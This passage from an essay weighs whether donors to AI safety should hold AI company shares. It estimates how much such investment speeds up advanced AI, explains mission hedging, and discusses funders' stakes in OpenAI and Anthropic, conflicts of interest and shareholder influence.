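| How an investor uses $1 million | Frontier company | Application firm |
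|---|---|---|
| Direct funding, 2023 total | 60 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Direct funding, 2026 total | 17 to 42 seconds | 1.7 to 4.2 seconds |
| The same, with a net share of 0.3 | 5 to 13 seconds | 0.5 to 1.3 seconds |
| Buying existing shares, 2026 total | 0.3 to 0.8 seconds | 0.03 to 0.08 seconds |

At the earlier price of about $5,800 a second, the direct investment in a frontier company does roughly $30,000 to $70,000 of harm. That is a few cents per dollar invested, so an investor who makes a profit could offset it with a donation. Buying existing shares does less than $5,000 of harm.

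These figures may be too low for frontier companies. Christiano was guessing about AI investment in general, and by the earlier calculation a dollar of AGI research could do about five times as much as the average dollar. Before adjusting for the net share, a direct investment in a frontier company would then speed up advanced AI by 1.4 to 3.5 minutes, and one in an application firm by about 8 to 21 seconds.

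The higher figures fit the estimates for engineers better. In the earlier example, a frontier company spent $3 million a year on each researcher, or $15 million over five years. With a net share of 0.3, the higher figures make that spending worth 6 to 16 minutes, compared with the 26 minutes calculated for a frontier engineer. The two methods agree to within a factor of about four, which is somewhat reassuring, though both rest on guesses.

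### Mission hedging

So far, owning AI shares looks mildly harmful or irrelevant. But a donor might still want to own them, because they will probably rise if AI advances quickly, and she may want more money for safety research in exactly that case. Roth Tran calls this mission hedging, and her example is a foundation against lung cancer that buys tobacco shares. If people smoke more, the foundation has more money to help the additional smokers. The forum post *When to diversify?* uses a broader term, mission-correlated investing, for any attempt to have more money when money is more valuable.

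In Roth Tran's model, a foundation first chooses its investments. An unexpected event then changes both the amount of harmful activity and the value of the investments, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Moving a dollar from one asset to another changes the foundation's expected success by the sum of three terms, if we leave aside donors' reactions and managers' feelings:

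change = (average value of a dollar × difference in expected return) + covariance of the value of a dollar with the difference in returns − harm done by the holding itself

The covariance is positive if the new asset does better than the old one when the foundation most needs money. The table above gives estimates of the last term, which Roth Tran thinks is usually very small for shares bought from other investors. She cites a model in which environmentally minded investors had to account for at least 20 per cent of investment in a polluting firm before it cleaned up.

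Suppose a donor has $1 million and expects to give it all to AI safety in a few years. She thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a dollar will do three times as much good if progress is fast. In this table, one unit of good is what $1 achieves at an effective charity.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by each dollar given | 3 | 1 | |
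| Value of a diversified fund | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Value of AI shares | $2.4 million | $0.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Good done with the fund | 4.5 million | 1.5 million | 3.0 million |
| Good done with AI shares | 7.2 million | 0.4 million | 3.8 million |

The AI shares earn less on average but produce 0.8 million more units of good, because she has the money when it is most useful. If she buys them on the stock market, the purchase does less than $5,000 of harm, which hardly affects the result.

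Now suppose she gets the same returns, and so the same hedge, by putting her $1 million into a frontier company that couldn't have raised it elsewhere. Her net share is one. At the original price, a shift of 138 seconds would do $800,000 of harm and cancel her whole gain. By the higher estimate, her investment causes a shift of between 83 and 209 seconds, so she may well do more harm than good.

The hedge also fails if money isn't sufficiently more useful when progress is fast. With these returns, the shares beat the fund only if a dollar does at least 1.2 times as much good in the fast case. A donor might think it would do less, because researchers would have too little time to use the money. The hedge also requires that she can sell before the crucial period. If the research is urgent in 2028, a private stake that she can't sell until 2030 won't help fund it.

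#### How much to hedge

Roth Tran showed that some foundations should own more of a harmful industry than an ordinary investor would, but not how much more. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* extends a standard model of portfolio choice to calculate the amount. Its author later applied the model to AI and concluded that, under most of the assumptions tested, a donor's next dollar would do more good in a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money than in AI shares.

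The main reason was that share prices seemed to follow progress only loosely. Across 66 American industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged only 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match. Subtracting the whole market's movement reduced it to 0.04. Progress on machine learning benchmarks had a correlation of 0.17 with an index of semiconductor companies and 0.15 with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. On those figures, an ordinary index fund hedges against AI progress about as well as chip shares do.

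The benchmark data end in 2021, when games were still a large part of Nvidia's business. Chip makers' profits now depend far more on AI, so the correlation may well be higher. The conclusion also depended on how the value of money changes with AI progress, which the author admitted to more or less making up. In a version where donors' wealth simply grows until AGI arrives, no reasonable inputs favoured hedging.

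Concentrated holdings also tend to grow more slowly than diversified ones with the same average return, because their returns vary more. Over many years, an investment's compound growth is roughly its average yearly return minus half its variance. Suppose a world index fund grows at 5 per cent a year and its returns have a standard deviation of 15 per cent. AI shares with the same average return but a standard deviation of 30 per cent would grow at only about 1.6 per cent, so a donor who held them as a hedge would give up about 3.4 percentage points of growth a year.

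Some people recommend AI shares to donors because they think other investors underestimate AI, leaving the shares underpriced. If they are right, the shares are a good purchase for anyone, including people who don't care about safety. This reason differs from hedging, because a hedger can expect a lower return than the market's and still want to buy. Investors who confuse the two reasons may keep their shares after the price has risen and they are no longer a bargain, or sell a useful hedge because it has performed badly.

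### Frontier companies, chip makers and data firms

A donor wants shares that gain value as AI advances but do little to cause that progress. These rankings are judgements based on how each kind of firm earns and raises money.

| Investment | Value as a hedge | Effect of the purchase on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| New shares in a private frontier company | Strong if that company does well, but hard to sell | Largest, since the company can spend the money on chips and staff |
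| Existing shares in a large technology company with a frontier laboratory | Moderate, since advertising or retail also drives the price | Very small |
| Existing shares in a leading AI chip maker | Probably strong, since every developer needs chips | Very small while sales pay for growth |
| New shares in a chip start-up | Uncertain, since most start-ups fail | Could be large if its chips relieve a shortage |
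| Existing shares in a general data firm | Weak, and possibly negative | Almost none |
| New shares in a general data start-up | Weak | Small, unless its product or staff move to the frontier |

As a hedge, chip makers have an advantage over frontier companies because the donor doesn't need to guess which developer will win. Chip makers would still do badly if progress came from using chips more efficiently, or if developers designed their own chips. Buying the investment does very little to speed up advanced AI as long as the chip maker has more cash than it can usefully invest.

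General data firms do least to advance AI, but they are poor hedges against fast AI progress. Fast progress might increase demand for databases, or it might let customers have an AI agent build their own. In the second case, the firms' shares would fall when a safety donor wanted more money. An investor who only wants to avoid speeding up AI can still hold them without much thought.

Roth Tran suggests ways to hedge without owning the objectionable company's shares, such as buying options on them or buying a group of other shares that tend to move with them. For example, an opponent of smoking could buy shares in a company that makes medical devices for smokers' illnesses. For AI, electricity suppliers might be a similar substitute, though they also support frontier AI by powering its data centres. These substitutes usually follow the objectionable company less closely than its own shares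 do, which makes the hedge weaker.

### What safety funders have done

People who fund AI safety have also financed frontier AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million to OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, was an early investor in DeepMind. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also invested in that round.

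A hedge is useful only if the donor still controls it when the money is needed. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried promised large sums for AI safety, invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. FTX collapsed that year, and its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. The shares had risen as AI advanced, as a hedger would hope, but none of the money went to safety research.

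Tallinn said in 2023 that Anthropic took safety more seriously than other AI companies, but that he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work. Moskovitz reportedly moved a stake in Anthropic worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, so that he wouldn't profit from it personally. He still has a motive for wanting the company to succeed, because a higher share price would mean more money for the causes he supports.

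By 2026, much of the money that might go to AI safety depended on the value of Anthropic. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, most of which is presumably in the company's shares. This weakens the case for a smaller donor to hedge against fast AI progress. If AI advances quickly, the co-founders will have far more to give, so an extra dollar from her may do less good than it seems. She might do more good by holding assets that keep their value if AI shares crash, when other donors would have to cut their grants.

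One critic on the effective altruism forum thinks safety donors should sell their AI shares. The critic compares them to climate donors who own oil companies, and says they keep promising to sell later while the price goes up. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but judging the effects of these investments requires distinguishing Anthropic's early investors, whose money paid for chips and researchers, from someone who bought Alphabet shares from a pension fund.

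Roth Tran calls mission hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and doesn't oppose divestment in general (American Economic Association, 2019). A university has no single mission that oil shares could hedge, so selling them to express disapproval may suit it better. She thinks a well-known fund's divestment is powerful mainly because it encourages others to follow. A prominent safety funder that sold its AI shares and explained why might therefore lead others to sell too, while an unknown investor's sale would have only the effect of the trade itself.

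### Conflicts of interest

A donor who owns AI shares gains when AI companies prosper, but some of the most useful safety work might make those companies less profitable. She might have to decide whether to fund a campaign for a law that would halve the value of her portfolio. Roth Tran noticed a similar problem for foundation staff, who may put less effort into reducing smoking if their salaries come from an endowment that consists largely of tobacco shares.

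Personal ties can also complicate the choice. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, who worked there, and that he shared a house with Amodei and Christiano. Disclosure lets outsiders give a judgement less weight, but it doesn't correct the judgement. In a field this small, a grantmaker, its advisers and the staff of the company it is assessing may all know one another, and independent reviewers are hard to find.

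A funder can limit the problem by leaving grant decisions to people who own none of the shares and don't know how the endowment is invested. It could also choose a sale date or price before it has any reason to delay selling. An investor who holds AI companies only through a broad index fund has a weaker conflict of interest, since a law that hurts AI developers might help other firms in the fund.

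### Whether careful investors improve a company

Investors who worry about AI often argue that they should own a company rather than leave it to people who don't care. Berk and van Binsbergen argue similarly against divestment. Shareholders who sell for moral reasons probably care more than the buyers who replace them, so the company loses the owners most likely to press for better conduct. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that concerned investors use their votes, or buy a majority and replace the managers.

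This is hard to do at the companies that matter most for AI. A stake of $1 million in a company worth $1 trillion carries about one vote in a million. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's, so other shareholders can't outvote them. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose most of the board, which protects the company from careless investors but also limits the influence of careful ones.

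Small shareholders can still ask questions and submit proposals for a vote. When Roth Tran wrote, American rules let anyone who had held just $2,000 of shares for a year put a proposal to other shareholders. This gives an activist a reason to own a few shares, but not to put her savings into them.

Early investors have more influence, since a start-up may accept conditions in return for money. OpenAI is the best-known test of how long such influence lasts. Karnofsky left its board in 2021. The board that dismissed Sam Altman two years later still included people worried about AI risk and had the legal power to remove him. The dismissal failed because nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Tallinn said afterwards that the world shouldn't rely on such voluntary arrangements working as intended. This is only one case, though, and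 the grant may have improved OpenAI's conduct in ways that outsiders never saw.

In theory, an investor needs very little influence to offset the harm her investment does. If her $1 million does $70,000 of harm, and extinction costs $100 trillion as before, she breaks even by lowering the chance of extinction by one in 1.4 billion. Such a change is too small to detect, so nobody could show that she had failed to make it. She might also raise the risk undetectably, because her name could reassure other investors or new recruits that a company is safe when it isn't. An increase of one in 1.4 billion would double the harm.

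A specific plan is better evidence that an investor can influence a company than a general hope of doing so. Before investing, she can write down what she wants the company to do, who there could agree to it, and what she will do if they refuse. A founder who needs her money may sign a commitment to outside testing. If the funding round is already full and the shares carry no votes, she has little to bargain with and should judge the investment by its returns and its effect on when advanced AI arrives.
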